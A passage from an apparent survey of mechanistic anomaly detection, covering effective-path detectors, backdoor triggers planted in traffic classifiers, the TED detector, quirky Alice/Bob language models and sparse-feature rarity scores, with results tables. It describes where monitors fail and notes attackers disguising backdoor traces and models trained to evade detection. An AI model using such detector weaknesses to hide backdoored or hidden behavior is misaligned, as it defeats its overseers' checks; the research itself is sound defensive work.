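To find out what activated a late neuron, one can start from the output and work backward. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, did this with a method adapted from software profiling, which records the parts of a program that run for a given input. Their method finds an image's "effective path", a small set of neurons and connections that accounts for most of the predicted class's score. It takes these steps:

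1. Start at the output neuron for the predicted class.
2. Multiply each input to the neuron by its weight to get that input's contribution.
3. Keep the fewest inputs that together contribute at least a share θ of the neuron's value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every neuron kept, layer by layer, back to the image.

Suppose three inputs contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a neuron whose value is 10. With θ at 0.5, the path must account for at least 5, so it keeps only the first input. With θ at 0.8, it must account for at least 8, so it keeps the first two, which contribute 9.

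In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the inputs (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.3) both produced an output of 0.6. With θ at 0.5, the effective path for (0.5, 0.8) runs from *x*₂ through the first hidden neuron, while the one for (0.5, 0.3) runs from *x*₁ through the second. Effective paths include only inputs that raise a neuron's value, so the path for (0.5, 0.3) leaves out *x*₂, even though *x*₂ lowered the output by 0.9. If an input works by switching something off, its effective path won't show this directly.

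An older method looks for "critical data routing paths". It puts an adjustable gate on every channel and tunes the gates for one image, closing as many as possible without changing the network's prediction (*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, 2020). The channels whose gates stay open form the path. On AlexNet, an older photograph classifier, Qiu and colleagues took about 106 seconds per image to tune the gates and 1.4 seconds to extract an effective path. The gates also have graded values that differ between images, so there is no simple way to merge the paths of many images into one.

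### Comparing an image with its class

Effective paths are easy to merge because each connection is either on the path or not. Qiu and colleagues built each class's route from every connection on the path of at least one correctly classified training image in that class. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the average overlap between two digits' routes was about 0.5, meaning that about half of the connections in at least one of the two routes were in both. The overlap was 0.6 for 5 and 8, which look alike, while the digit 1 had an average overlap of 0.35 with the others.

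A new image's similarity score is the share of its path that lies in the predicted class's route. If its path has 200 connections and 190 of them are in the class's route, the score is 0.95. On LeNet, nearly all normal digits scored 1, while most adversarial images scored lower.

For larger networks, Qiu and colleagues computed the score separately in each layer. They also traced a second path from the class with the second-highest output. When an attack changes a network's answer, this runner-up is often the correct class, so its path fits the class unusually well. The detector therefore adds up the scores for the predicted class and subtracts those for the runner-up, with a separate weight for each layer. The subtraction probably wouldn't help with the checkerboard on a picture of an airplane, because the predicted class is correct.

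In these 2019 experiments, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet, 0.85 to 0.86 on AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 on ResNet-50, a deeper network. It was lower, at 0.82, for BIM, an attack that alters all the pixels over many small steps.

Qiu and colleagues pooled the adversarial images from all the attacks, fitted the detector's layer weights on 10% of them and tested it on the other 90%, so the detector was not purely unsupervised. A defender with only a trusted set couldn't fit the weights this way. However, the detector also worked well on kinds of attack left out of the fitting.

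A class's route also doesn't record how many training images used each connection. If one airplane image in 1,000 uses a certain connection, a route that combines 5,000 airplane images has a 99% chance of including it, and the connection then counts as much as one that every airplane image uses. Poisoned training images therefore cause the same problem here as they do for the pattern monitor.

Storing a count for each connection would preserve the frequencies. A network has far fewer connections than possible routes, so a trusted set could be enough to estimate them reasonably well. But a rare route can consist entirely of common connections, just as every gate in Thomas Read's backdoored formula receives only common combinations of values.

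### Later tests of effective paths

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) showed that longer paths improve detection only up to a point. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.94 as θ increased from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell to 0.91 at 0.9, because the paths of different classes then overlapped more. In software, tracing the path took about 15 times as long as running AlexNet itself. Specialized hardware and a simpler rule for choosing neurons cut the extra time to about 2%, with slightly lower accuracy.

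Gan and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who knew how it worked. It still detected these attacks, but less accurately than ordinary ones. The researchers designed the attacks themselves and called them a best effort, so the test doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

In *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found larger weaknesses when they tested effective paths on five classifiers of digits, small photographs and house numbers. They also tried a variant that picks neurons from each class's route and checks whether their combination of activations falls within the usual range for normal images. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the classifiers and the attacks or datasets in each group.

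| Anomalous images | Similarity to the class's route | Activations along the route |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 0.73–0.99 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Images from other datasets | 0.78–0.98 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.70–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fooling images | 0.42–0.54 | 1.00 |

Fooling images are meaningless to people but have been adjusted until the network confidently assigns them to a class. Similarity to the class's route detected them no better than guessing. With a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, this method caught between 0.04% and 8.5% of fooling images, depending on the classifier. Zhao and colleagues explain that tracing starts from the predicted class, so when the network is as confident as it is on a normal image, the path looks normal too. Qiu and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.91 for unrecognizable images on AlexNet, so the result may depend on the network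 or on how the detector combines its scores.

The weakness matters for backdoors, which can also produce confident outputs. The variant's success suggests that the path's neurons carry signs of an anomaly, but that reducing each connection to "used" or "not used" discards those signs. The variant is also harder to distinguish from an ordinary activation detector, because it records activations at up to 21 neurons per layer and no longer measures how unusual the path is.

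Zhao and colleagues' own detector did even better on most tests, but they selected the neurons it uses based on how well those neurons separated normal images from known anomalies. They also found tracing slow on deep networks. Tracing one image took 24 seconds on one version of ResNet, so tracing all 50,000 training images would take about two weeks.

### Finding a trigger in network traffic

Høyheim and colleagues looked for unusual active paths by grouping inputs instead of merging their routes. Their classifier labels network flows, which are summaries of traffic between two computers, as benign or malicious. It has 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The dataset contained about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company's network.

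The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of the flows and relabeled the malicious ones among them as benign. The trigger used the "time to live", a number in each packet that limits how many devices can forward the packet. In the original data, the highest value in a flow was always between 62 and 64. They raised it to 66 in the poisoned flows, and the trained classifier then let through almost any malicious flow with that value.

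To find the trigger, the method first takes the flows that the classifier labeled benign and computes how much each feature contributed to that decision. As before, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its slope in the linear function for that input. The method then reduces the lists of contributions to fewer dimensions, clusters them, and treats the largest cluster as normal. For every other cluster, it ranks the features by how far their average contributions differ from those in the largest cluster, and an analyst inspects the top-ranked features.

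The clustering found two groups. The smaller contained 3,233 flows, all with a time to live of 66, while the larger contained more than 38,000 flows, only three of which had that value. The time to live was also the feature that differed most between the groups, so an analyst would have known to examine it.

A second experiment added another feature to the trigger, the lowest time to live in a flow. The contributions of the two trigger features again differed most, but the differences were smaller, and 430 of the 3,573 flows with the trigger (12%) ended up in the large cluster. Høyheim and colleagues therefore suspect that the method may be less reliable when a trigger is spread over several features.

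They then removed the backdoor without retraining. They identified the active paths that the suspicious cluster used more than 50 times and, on those paths, zeroed the weights between the trigger features and the first hidden layer. The table gives the share of malicious flows that the classifier recognized before and after this change.

| Features in the trigger | No trigger, before | No trigger, after | With trigger, before | With trigger, after |
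|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 91.3% | 90.9% | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The change hardly affected traffic without the trigger. In the one-feature experiment, though, the classifier labeled 1.1% of benign flows with the trigger as malicious, up from 0.02%.

The method needs data that already contain the trigger, because it can compute contributions only for inputs run through the network. Without triggered inputs, no separate cluster forms, and the weights that respond to the trigger don't stand out. The method is therefore useful for searching a poisoned training set or a log of past traffic. Unlike most of the detectors described so far, it doesn't need a trusted set, but it does need enough triggered inputs to form a cluster. The researchers poisoned only 1% of the data, but flows with the trigger made up about 8% of those in the two clusters.

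This test was also easy because the trigger used values that never occurred in normal traffic. A simple range check on each feature would have found them. Høyheim and colleagues used a single synthetic dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare their method with others. They note that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless but unusually strong correlation in the data, so the analyst must make that judgment.

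### Following an input's neighbors

A route can also be described by which other inputs have similar activations at each layer. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TED, a detector that compares a new input's activations in each layer with those of clean reference inputs from every class. TED sorts the references from nearest to farthest and records the position of the first one that belongs to the predicted class, which gives a list with one rank per layer.

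An ordinary picture of an airplane should be close to other airplanes in every layer, so its ranks in three successive layers might be 3, 1 and 1. A frog with the checkerboard on it starts out close to other frogs and gets close to airplanes only near the end, so its ranks might be 60, 25 and 1. Ranks are easier to compare across layers than distances, which are affected by the layers' different sizes. TED uses PCA to model the lists of ranks from the clean references and flags new lists that don't fit. The jailbreak detector that gave an isolation forest one number per layer uses a similar kind of rank.

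Mo and colleagues designed a backdoor for their main test that is hard to detect. It works only on images of one class, and its trigger is different for every image. On digits, small photographs and traffic signs, TED detected all the images that activated the backdoor, with false alarms on about 5% of normal images. The best of the four older detectors detected between 82.5% and 100%.

The test also included images from other classes that carried a trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. TED flagged at most 4% of these, whereas the best older detector flagged 47% on the small photographs and 63% on the traffic signs. TED therefore seems to respond to how the trigger affects the network's computation, as mechanistic anomaly detection requires, and not just to the trigger's presence in the image.

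TED did less well on some other tasks. Its AUROC was 0.997 on photographs in 100 categories but 0.93 on the faces of 83 people. On language models that classify tweets as toxic or not, it caught 92% to 95% of the triggered texts but also flagged about 20% of normal ones. Because TED sets its threshold to treat a chosen share of the clean references as outliers, it flags roughly that share of normal inputs even when the model has no backdoor.

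The frog's ranks look abnormal because it starts among images of a different class. An airplane with the checkerboard on it would probably be close to other airplanes in every layer, so its ranks could look normal even if the checkerboard alone determined the label. TED is therefore best suited to detecting wrong outputs, and may miss a correct output produced for the wrong reason.

In Mo and colleagues' tests, attackers who knew about TED could evade it only by making the network much less accurate on the class they targeted. But according to *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a version meant to withstand such attackers, TED can be vulnerable to backdoors designed to distort the neighbor relationships it relies on. Another variant, *TED++* (2025), calculates the ranks differently so that it can work with very few clean reference inputs.

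### Choices of expert

In mixture-of-experts models, a router explicitly selects the route, so a monitor could record it with almost no overhead instead of reconstructing it afterward. In the usual design, described in *BadMoE* (2025), the router scores every expert in a layer for each token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the few highest-scoring experts, weighted by their scores.

Counting how often each complete route occurs would be impractical because there are too many routes. Mixtral, a language model with eight experts per layer, uses two of them for each token, so each layer has 28 possible pairs. With 32 layers, a single token has about 10⁴⁶ possible routes. OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts, which allows 4.4 billion combinations in one layer. A monitor could instead count how often trusted inputs use each expert, but this would lose information about which experts are used together.

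Such counts can differ between kinds of prompt. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares how often three models use each expert on harmful and harmless prompts, and uses entropy to measure how evenly the differences are spread over the experts. Entropy is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. With no system prompt and only each token's top expert counted, entropy was 1.42 for GPT-OSS, 1.66 for OLMoE and 3.17 for Mixtral. Mixtral's entropy may be higher because it has only a few large experts, so each has to handle many kinds of text. A monitor based on expert choices might therefore work less well on Mixtral than on models with many specialized experts.

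This comparison of averages did not test whether the choice of experts can identify a single unusual prompt. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject matter, so the model could route them to different experts even if it processed both normally.

Backdoors provide a more direct but artificial example. The attack in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) is designed to send triggered inputs to a particular group of experts. A monitor could check for use of that group, but backdoors that arise in other ways may not use a separate group of experts. There is limited evidence that rare expert choices are a useful warning sign.

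Evidence is also thin for attribution graphs, the closest counterpart to effective paths in language models. An attribution graph traces how a model's internal features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. Two ordinary prompts can produce very different graphs, so a detector would need a rule for which differences matter. Merging many graphs into one would again discard their frequencies. Attribution patching estimates how much each part of the model affected the output, which gives a list of numbers that an ordinary outlier detector can score without comparing graphs.

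## Outlier scores on the internals of language models

To test whether an outlier detector can tell one internal process from another, researchers need a language model that answers questions in two known ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". The table lists six of the paper's 12 datasets.

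| Dataset | Question | Bob says yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | The result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | The city is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | The city is in the Eastern Hemisphere |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | The review contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
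| NLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | The second sentence contains a negation such as "not" |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | The answer appears in the accompanying passage |

A city of a million people in India gets a yes under both rules, so the answer doesn't show which rule the model used. The airplane picture with a checkerboard on it is ambiguous in the same way. A city of the same size in Spain gets a yes for Alice and a no for Bob.

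### A probe in every layer

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, on each dataset. Their anomaly detector uses probes, which are simple linear classifiers that read one layer's activations. It takes these steps:

1. In each layer, train a probe to predict Alice's answer, using only the easiest quarter of the questions.
2. For each of these questions, list the log-odds of "yes" according to every layer's probe.
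3. Compute the mean and covariance of these lists.
4. Score a new prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the mean.

This reduces thousands of activations per layer to a single number, and the distance then responds to disagreements between layers. Suppose two probes give log-odds with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 on trusted prompts. A prompt with log-odds of 2 from both probes has a distance of 2.1. A prompt with 2 from one probe and −2 from the other has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. Bob's prompts may well produce such disagreements, because probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer on them, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's faulty one.

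The detector learned what was normal from easy questions, then had to separate Bob's prompts from Alice's on the hardest quarter of the questions. With the two best kinds of probe, AUROC averaged 0.95 over 11 datasets. It was close to 1 on most datasets where the model behaved very differently for the two names, and it varied little between models. Mallen and colleagues left out the Population dataset because "yes" was the right answer to every easy question in it.

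However, every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and none contained "Bob". A detector could therefore do well by responding to the name, whether or not the model used the faulty rule.

### New names and harder questions

In a follow-up at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names and questions below the 25th percentile of difficulty. The test set uses the other 12 names from each group and questions above the 75th percentile. A good detector must therefore accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal, as long as the model answers them in its usual way.

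Each dataset had its own fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B and of Mistral 7B. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder on several datasets, often much harder, and easier only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The earlier detectors had probably relied partly on the names.

The new names did not fully solve this problem. Fine-tuning covered all 32 names, so a model could learn which group each name belongs to, and a detector could respond to the group instead of the faulty rule. The results for modular addition on Mistral suggest that this happened. The model hardly learned to answer differently for the two groups, yet the best online detector had an AUROC of 0.999. A near-perfect score on a quirky model therefore does not prove that the detector found a different way of computing the answer.

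### What the detectors measured

The simplest detectors used each layer's activation vector, which has 4,096 coordinates in both models. Others used attribution patching, which Johnston and colleagues applied to the attention heads (32 per layer), the units that move information between tokens.

Let *y* be the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", *a* the output of one attention head on the current prompt, and *ā* the head's average output. To measure the head's effect exactly, one would replace *a* with *ā*, run the rest of the model again and see how *y* changed. Attribution patching approximates the change as

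(*ā* − *a*) · ∂*y*/∂*a*

For example, suppose a head outputs (3, 1), its average output is (1, 1) and the gradient ∂*y*/∂*a* is (0.5, −2). The estimated effect is (−2)(0.5) + (0)(−2) = −1, so replacing the head's output with its average would lower *y* by about 1. One backward pass gives the gradients for all 1,024 heads, whereas measuring the effects exactly would take 1,024 partial reruns of the model.

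The estimated effects reflect the model's computational path more closely than the activations do, because a head can have an unusual output that doesn't affect the answer, in which case its estimated effect is close to zero. A related measure, probe shift, estimates how strongly changes in earlier layers would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer from a given layer.

On Llama only, Johnston and colleagues also tried re-expressing the activations with either a sparse autoencoder or a normalizing flow, a reversible network that reshapes complicated data until they fit a simple probability distribution. They had trained both on the original Llama, not on its quirky versions.

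### How the detectors scored unusual values

Besides the Mahalanobis distance, the online detectors used the local outlier factor, which compares how far a new point is from its nearest trusted neighbors with how far those neighbors are from their own neighbors. If the neighbors are 1 apart and the new point is 5 away from them, the factor is roughly 5. If the neighbors are also 5 apart, the factor is about 1. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, which measures every point from a single mean, the local outlier factor can treat several separate clusters as normal.

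The best offline detector used a quantum entropy score. It rescales the data so that trusted inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, then finds the direction in which unlabeled test inputs vary most. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that one direction.

Suppose half of the test inputs are anomalous and lie 4 standard deviations from the rest in one direction. This adds only 16 (4²) to their squared Mahalanobis distance, which is hardly noticeable in 4,096 dimensions. But the shift raises the variance of the test set along that direction from 1 to 5, which should stand out if there are enough test inputs. The method depends on anomalies being common. If only one test input in a thousand were anomalous, the variance would rise to 1.016, but anomalies were not rare in the experiments with quirky models.

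Johnston and colleagues also scored each new input by counting the sparse features that are active on it but were never active on any trusted input. Of all their scores, this count comes closest to detecting a rare route. It applies Christiano's rarity rule to each feature separately, with the cutoff at zero occurrences. Like the monitor for activation patterns, it treats a feature that was active on one trusted input as no more suspicious than one that was active on all of them. It also can't detect a rare combination of familiar features.

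### Results on the two models

The table gives the AUROC of the main detectors, averaged over datasets. Each detector combines the scores from several layers where possible.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution effects, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
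| Never-seen sparse features, count | Online | not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

On Llama, the count of never-seen features did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 on the output of the normalizing flow. The flow's own probability estimate scored only 0.581. EleutherAI's second project update suggests that the fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

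Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A probe trained to recognize common misconceptions averaged 0.642. The other method, which rephrased each question to suggest that the answer is no and measured how much the model's answer changed, averaged 0.506.

The offline setting did not help every detector. On Mistral, two other offline methods that model the trusted and test inputs as separate bell-shaped distributions averaged 0.828 and 0.778, below the best online detectors. EleutherAI's first update explains that quirky models may also make offline detection easier because Bob always uses the same faulty rule. If a model misbehaved in more ways than there were examples, each anomaly could be different, leaving no cluster to find.

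Most of the detectors could often pick up internal differences between the two kinds of prompt even when the answers were identical. When Johnston and colleagues included only questions on which Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations had an average AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.807 on questions where the rules disagree. The quantum entropy score reached 0.926 and 0.964, respectively. The groups of names may account for some of the internal differences.

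### An isolation forest on Mistral's activations

EleutherAI's first update also tests isolation forests directly. The researchers grew a separate forest of 20 trees for each layer, using Mistral's activations from the trusted set. The table compares the isolation forest's AUROC with that of the local outlier factor on the same activations.

| Dataset | Forest, average layer | Forest, layer 13 | Local outlier factor, average layer |
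|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic datasets | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Population | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Hemisphere | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| NLI | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SciQ | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Layer 13 was the forest's best layer on average, but identifying it required labeled anomalies, which a defender wouldn't have. Averaged across layers, the forest did worse than the local outlier factor on all nine datasets, with an overall average of 0.67 compared to 0.75.

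The results for arithmetic in layer 13 are still surprisingly good. With the usual limit of eight splits per tree, 20 trees test an input at most 160 times, so they can use no more than 4% of the coordinates. For the forest to succeed, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must have been large and spread over many coordinates. Dilution is a serious problem for subtler anomalies.

The forest did much better on NLI when EleutherAI gave it attribution effects rather than activations, reaching an AUROC of 0.88. The improvement probably wasn't mainly due to having fewer numbers to split on, because the other online detectors also had trouble with NLI when they used activations. Across eight datasets, the average AUROC on attribution effects was 0.76 for the forest and 0.83 for the local outlier factor.

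### Why Llama was harder

On arithmetic, the best detectors scored about 1.0 on both Mistral and Llama. On other subjects, results differed sharply between the two models. On Population, the detectors averaged 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than guessing.

Part of the explanation is that Llama did not always become quirky. Johnston and colleagues give two lists of the datasets on which it didn't. Both include SciQ and Hemisphere, but one adds NLI and the other adds a dataset about authors. EleutherAI's second update helps resolve this discrepancy for the datasets in the results. It defines a quirkiness coefficient that is below zero when the model doesn't prefer the right set of answers for at least one of the two characters. Llama's coefficient was below zero on SciQ, NLI and Hemisphere.

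The Llama averages in the table above still include these three datasets, where there was little or no faulty behavior to detect. Without them, the average for the local outlier factor on activations rises from 0.762 to 0.843. But on the other six datasets that both models were tested on, the same detector averages 0.94 on Mistral and only 0.83 on Llama. Most of this gap comes from the Population dataset, where the detectors failed even though Llama had learned Bob's rule.

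EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic datasets and leaned more toward the correct answer even in Bob's prompts. Training Llama longer would probably not have made it quirkier, because the researchers had stopped training when its error on held-out questions was lowest. They called the results discouraging because a model could apparently develop anomalous behavior of practical importance without their methods reliably detecting it. They paused further work on mechanistic anomaly detection.

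### Separation between the two groups

The best predictor of success was how far apart the activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were. Johnston and colleagues measured this in each layer as

*S* = (squared distance between the two groups' means) / (total variance of all the activations)

No detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the two groups are the same size, the difference between their means accounts for *S*/4 of the total variance. A detector could therefore do well when this difference accounted for only 2.5% of the variance, but not when it accounted for less than 0.25%.

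A defender can't calculate *S* without knowing which prompts are anomalous. EleutherAI tried the variance of the model's output scores as a substitute, since it needs no labels, but it explained only 21% of the variation in separation. A defender who sees no alarms therefore can't easily tell whether the model is behaving normally or the detector can't separate the two ways of answering.

Layers also differ in how well they separate the groups. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* found that signs of backdoors were strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. Its detector combines the scores from all layers, which avoids having to choose a layer in advance.

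### When the trusted answers were all alike

SciQ was difficult for another reason. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set, and more than 99% were "false" in the test set. Johnston and colleagues had not intended such an extreme reversal.

A change that affects every test input can hide a smaller one that affects only the anomalies. Suppose each test input lies about 10 standard deviations from the trusted mean because its correct answer is "false", and Bob's rule shifts the anomalous inputs by another 3 in a perpendicular direction. The distances are then 10 for normal inputs and √(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4 for anomalous ones. Ordinary variation between questions can easily obscure a difference of 0.4. Without the shift common to all test inputs, the distances would be 0 and 3, which are much easier to tell apart.

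The reversal can even make the faulty answers look more normal than the correct ones. When the two rules disagree on a hard SciQ question, Alice's answer is almost always "false" and Bob's "true", and nearly every answer in the trusted set is also "true". On these questions, one detector based on probe shift had an AUROC of only 0.08 on Mistral, so it almost always ranked Alice's prompt as more anomalous than Bob's.

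Reversed answers do not always prevent detection, though. Several detectors did well on the Population dataset with Mistral despite the same problem. In EleutherAI's plots of layer 16, Alice-like and Bob-like prompts differ mainly along one direction of the activations, while easy and hard questions differ along another. Difficulty in this dataset depends on the size of the city, so the second direction may correspond to city size.

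### Faulty behavior that left few traces

On Sentiment, Llama clearly followed Bob's rule, but most online detectors missed it. The local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.488, and the count of never-seen features had 0.454. Probe shift did better, at 0.741.

One possible reason is that the model computes both answers for every prompt and selects one near the end. EleutherAI raised this possibility before testing sparse features. The same features might then be active for Alice and Bob, and only their effect on the answer would differ. Attribution patching could detect such a difference even if activations looked normal.

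An experiment on Mistral gives some support to the idea of a late choice. EleutherAI compared prompts that were identical except for the name, and estimated how much each connection between parts of the model contributed to the change in the answer. On several datasets, one of the most important connections ran between the MLPs (the feed-forward parts) of the last two layers. This analysis needs known examples of Bob's prompts, so it can't serve as a detector. The attribution detectors covered only attention heads, so they could not test a connection between two MLPs.

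### Different signals that did not add up

Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers. Counting never-seen sparse features gave almost the same results as measuring the Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99 between their AUROCs. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, but only 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on attribution effects.

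EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that attribution methods did not consistently beat detectors that use only activations, and that combining the two brought no improvement, even though partly independent signals could each catch what the other misses. On NLI, however, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 on Mistral's activations and 0.91 on attribution effects.

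The results for individual datasets suggest why. Joining the activations and effects into one vector gave results close to those for activations alone, probably because the thousands of activations outweighed the few dozen effects. This detector scored only 0.47 on NLI. Averaging the two anomaly scores gave results close to those for attribution alone on most datasets, perhaps because the scores were on different scales. Averaging reached 0.91 on NLI but did worse on Hemisphere than activations alone, which had reached 0.99.

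A better way of combining the two signals might help, but not enormously. The Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.87 in the first update (the later paper gives 0.82), and always knowing which of the two signals to trust would have given an average of about 0.91.

EleutherAI also tried these methods on adversarial images. In an ordinary image classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier trained to resist such attacks, it did no better than guessing, and attribution patching did only slightly better. EleutherAI did not test attacks designed to fool the detector as well.

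### Weighting features by their rarity

The count of never-seen features uses a very strict definition of rarity. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, proposed a graded score that takes into account how often each sparse feature was active in training:

*F*(*x*) = (reconstruction error)/*s* + sum over features of *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ)

Here *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active on the input, and *p*ᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. The reconstruction error is how badly the sparse features reproduce the original activations, and *s* is its typical value in training. A feature active on half of the training examples has a weight of 0, one active on 1% has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.01% has a weight of 9.2. Features active on more than half have negative weights, so they make an input look more normal. A feature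 that was never active would have an infinite weight, so it needs a small positive frequency instead of zero.

Suresh and colleagues first tested how sparse features respond to unfamiliar text in a small model trained only on simple stories without typing errors. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. Typos also activated more features in Llama 3.1 8B. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test fell from 67% to 51%. Extra active features can therefore be a warning that an answer may be wrong, but they do not show whether the cause is a harmful process or a badly typed question.

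They also report that successful jailbreaks look unusual by these measures. But *F* sums over separate features, so a new combination of common features would not raise its second term.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a detector for inputs outside a chosen subject area. In each layer, the detector averages the sparse features over all tokens, removes those that are active on too many kinds of text, and keeps only the strongest of the rest. It turns these into a list of ones and zeros and examines how the list changes from layer to layer, which is closer to recording a route through the model.

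Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach, building a detector that uses only the features most often active on safe text. Ignoring the other features raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss 20B and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma 4 26B, the two largest of six models, but hardly changed it on the smaller ones. Rare features evidently added more noise than information on the larger models. The two methods may differ because of their tasks, since specialized features are good indicators of a text's subject but not necessarily of whether it is safe.

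### Larger models

Johnston and colleagues wondered whether anomalies are harder to detect in models trained on more text, since their detectors did worse on the more capable Llama. Mallen and colleagues had found no clear trend with model size, and earlier work on harmful requests had found that detection was easier in larger models. Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. The table compares the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only safe examples, with a linear probe trained on labeled safe and unsafe ones.

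| Model | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | Share caught by Mahalanobis distance | Share caught by trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.76 | 26% | 88% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.89 | 46% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 | 41% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 | 46% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.84 | 42% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.90 | 64% | 94% |

Both shares are for a false alarm rate of 5% on safe inputs. Unsafe inputs were clearly hardest to detect in the smallest model, but detection did not improve steadily beyond 8 billion weights. A trained probe could catch most unsafe inputs from the activations of every model, so the difficulty was finding the relevant differences without labels. The unsafe inputs also differ from the safe ones in subject matter, which makes them a weaker test of whether a method detects differences in mechanism than quirky models, where both groups contain the same kinds of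 question.

An outlier score can still be useful alongside a trained detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* combined a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, with the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how unexpected the text is. With Gemma 2 9B, the combination raised the average share of failures caught by 7 percentage points. In a version based on the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the Mahalanobis distance helped most with text whose activations were far from the line between typical safe and unsafe examples. The guard model had not learned to recognize such text, but its activations showed that the text was unfamiliar.

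*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model. This method might be less affected by the change from easy to hard questions, because a hard but ordinary question should change both models' activations in similar ways, keeping the difference between them small. The method worked on the researchers' own models with hidden behaviors and on those from other developers. The researchers also tried training a suspect model to evade detection, but this failed unless the model also lost the hidden behavior.

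Attackers have had more success against other detectors that rely on activations. Keenan and colleagues report that such detectors can fail when an attacker disguises a backdoor's internal traces. Their method instead tests whether an output depends on the same weights as the outputs on trusted inputs.

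## Testing whether trusted examples share the same weights

If a network labels a picture "airplane" because of its wings, the label depends on the weights that detect wings. A small change to those weights should make the network more confident about all the airplanes it recognizes by their wings, or less confident about all of them. A label that comes from a checkerboard pattern depends on other weights, so the network's confidence in it should rise and fall in response to different changes. Keenan and colleagues built a detector on this idea. It uses the loss, which measures how unlikely the model considers an output and so rises when confidence falls. The detector slightly alters the weights many times, records how the loss on each input changes, and flags an input if its loss doesn't move with the losses on trusted inputs.

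Under functional attribution, an input's route is the set of weights that its output depends on, and a route is rare if few trusted inputs share it. The score uses no activations, so disguising a backdoor's activations should not be enough to evade it.

### Influence functions

The detector adapts influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s to estimate how much each data point affects a fitted model. Suppose we count one training example slightly more than the others and retrain. The loss on some other input then changes at a rate of about

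−*g*′ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

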